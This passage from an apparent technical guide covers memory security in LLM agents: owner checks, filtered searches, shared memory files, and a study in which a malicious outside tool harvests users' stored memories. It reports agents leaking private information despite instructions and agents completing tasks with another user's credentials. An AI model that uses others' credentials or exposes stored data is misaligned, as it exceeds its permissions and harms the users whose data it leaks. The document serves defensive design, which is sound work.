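The model supplies the note number, 88, and the harness supplies the 4417. If note 88 belongs to someone else, the database returns nothing. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, makes a similar check whenever someone approves, rejects or merges a memory. Without it, someone with access to one agent might guess or collect the identifiers of another agent's memories and act on them. A failed check always returns the same error message, so the message doesn't reveal whether the memory exists.

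Searches need the same limit, because similarity only measures how close two texts are and doesn't show whether a user may read them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a search of a shared store returned other users' entries. Keeping separate stores, filtering by owner, or checking the results could each prevent this. In the shop, filtering by owner would also stop the agent from finding customer 4471's toaster exception when it answers customer 4417.

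Telling the model to keep users' information apart is much weaker protection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which agents leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit privacy instructions. It attributes such leaks partly to training, since most models learn to talk with one user at a time rather than to track who is allowed to know what.

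An agent can misuse another user's stored data without any attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents that kept several users' login details in one memory. In 29 runs, the agent completed the task and passed the official check while using another person's credentials. This happened mainly when the memory held only one set of credentials for that app, which belonged to someone else but was worded as if it were the user's. Whether the agent misused an entry depended largely on whether the entry was tied to its owner. Tying entries to owners is a useful safeguard in a shared store, but the harness can prevent this misuse by never giving the agent other users' credentials.

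An owner filter can't protect memory that is meant to be shared. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's methods in a common file. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal unpublished work. Somebody has to decide what goes into such a file before the agent writes to it.

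Access rules must also cover every way an agent can retrieve the same text. The personal agent OpenClaw puts its main memory file in the prompt only in private sessions, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), but it also has a tool that searches all memory files. If a harness leaves a file out of the prompt in a group chat, it should also prevent the search tool from returning that file there.

### Private memories sent to outside tools

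Separate stores don't protect a user's memories if the agent itself sends them elsewhere. An agent booking a medical appointment may include a health condition from memory in its request to the booking service. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, showed that a malicious outside tool can exploit this to collect a user's memories, even when no other user can read that user's store. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, the tool obtained 47.0% of the stored records after users' requests had triggered it 20 times, and 80.0% when the number of triggers was unlimited. In services with many users, an attacker could also link the records to people's identities.

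Gao and colleagues studied systems that retrieve memories automatically. They didn't test agents in which the model has to request a memory, so their rates don't apply to those.

Developers can reduce the risk in either arrangement by limiting what each tool can receive. The courier's tracking service needs a parcel number and a postcode, so the shop's harness can reject any request to it that contains anything else. A tool that accepts free text, such as one for sending email, is harder to restrict this way.
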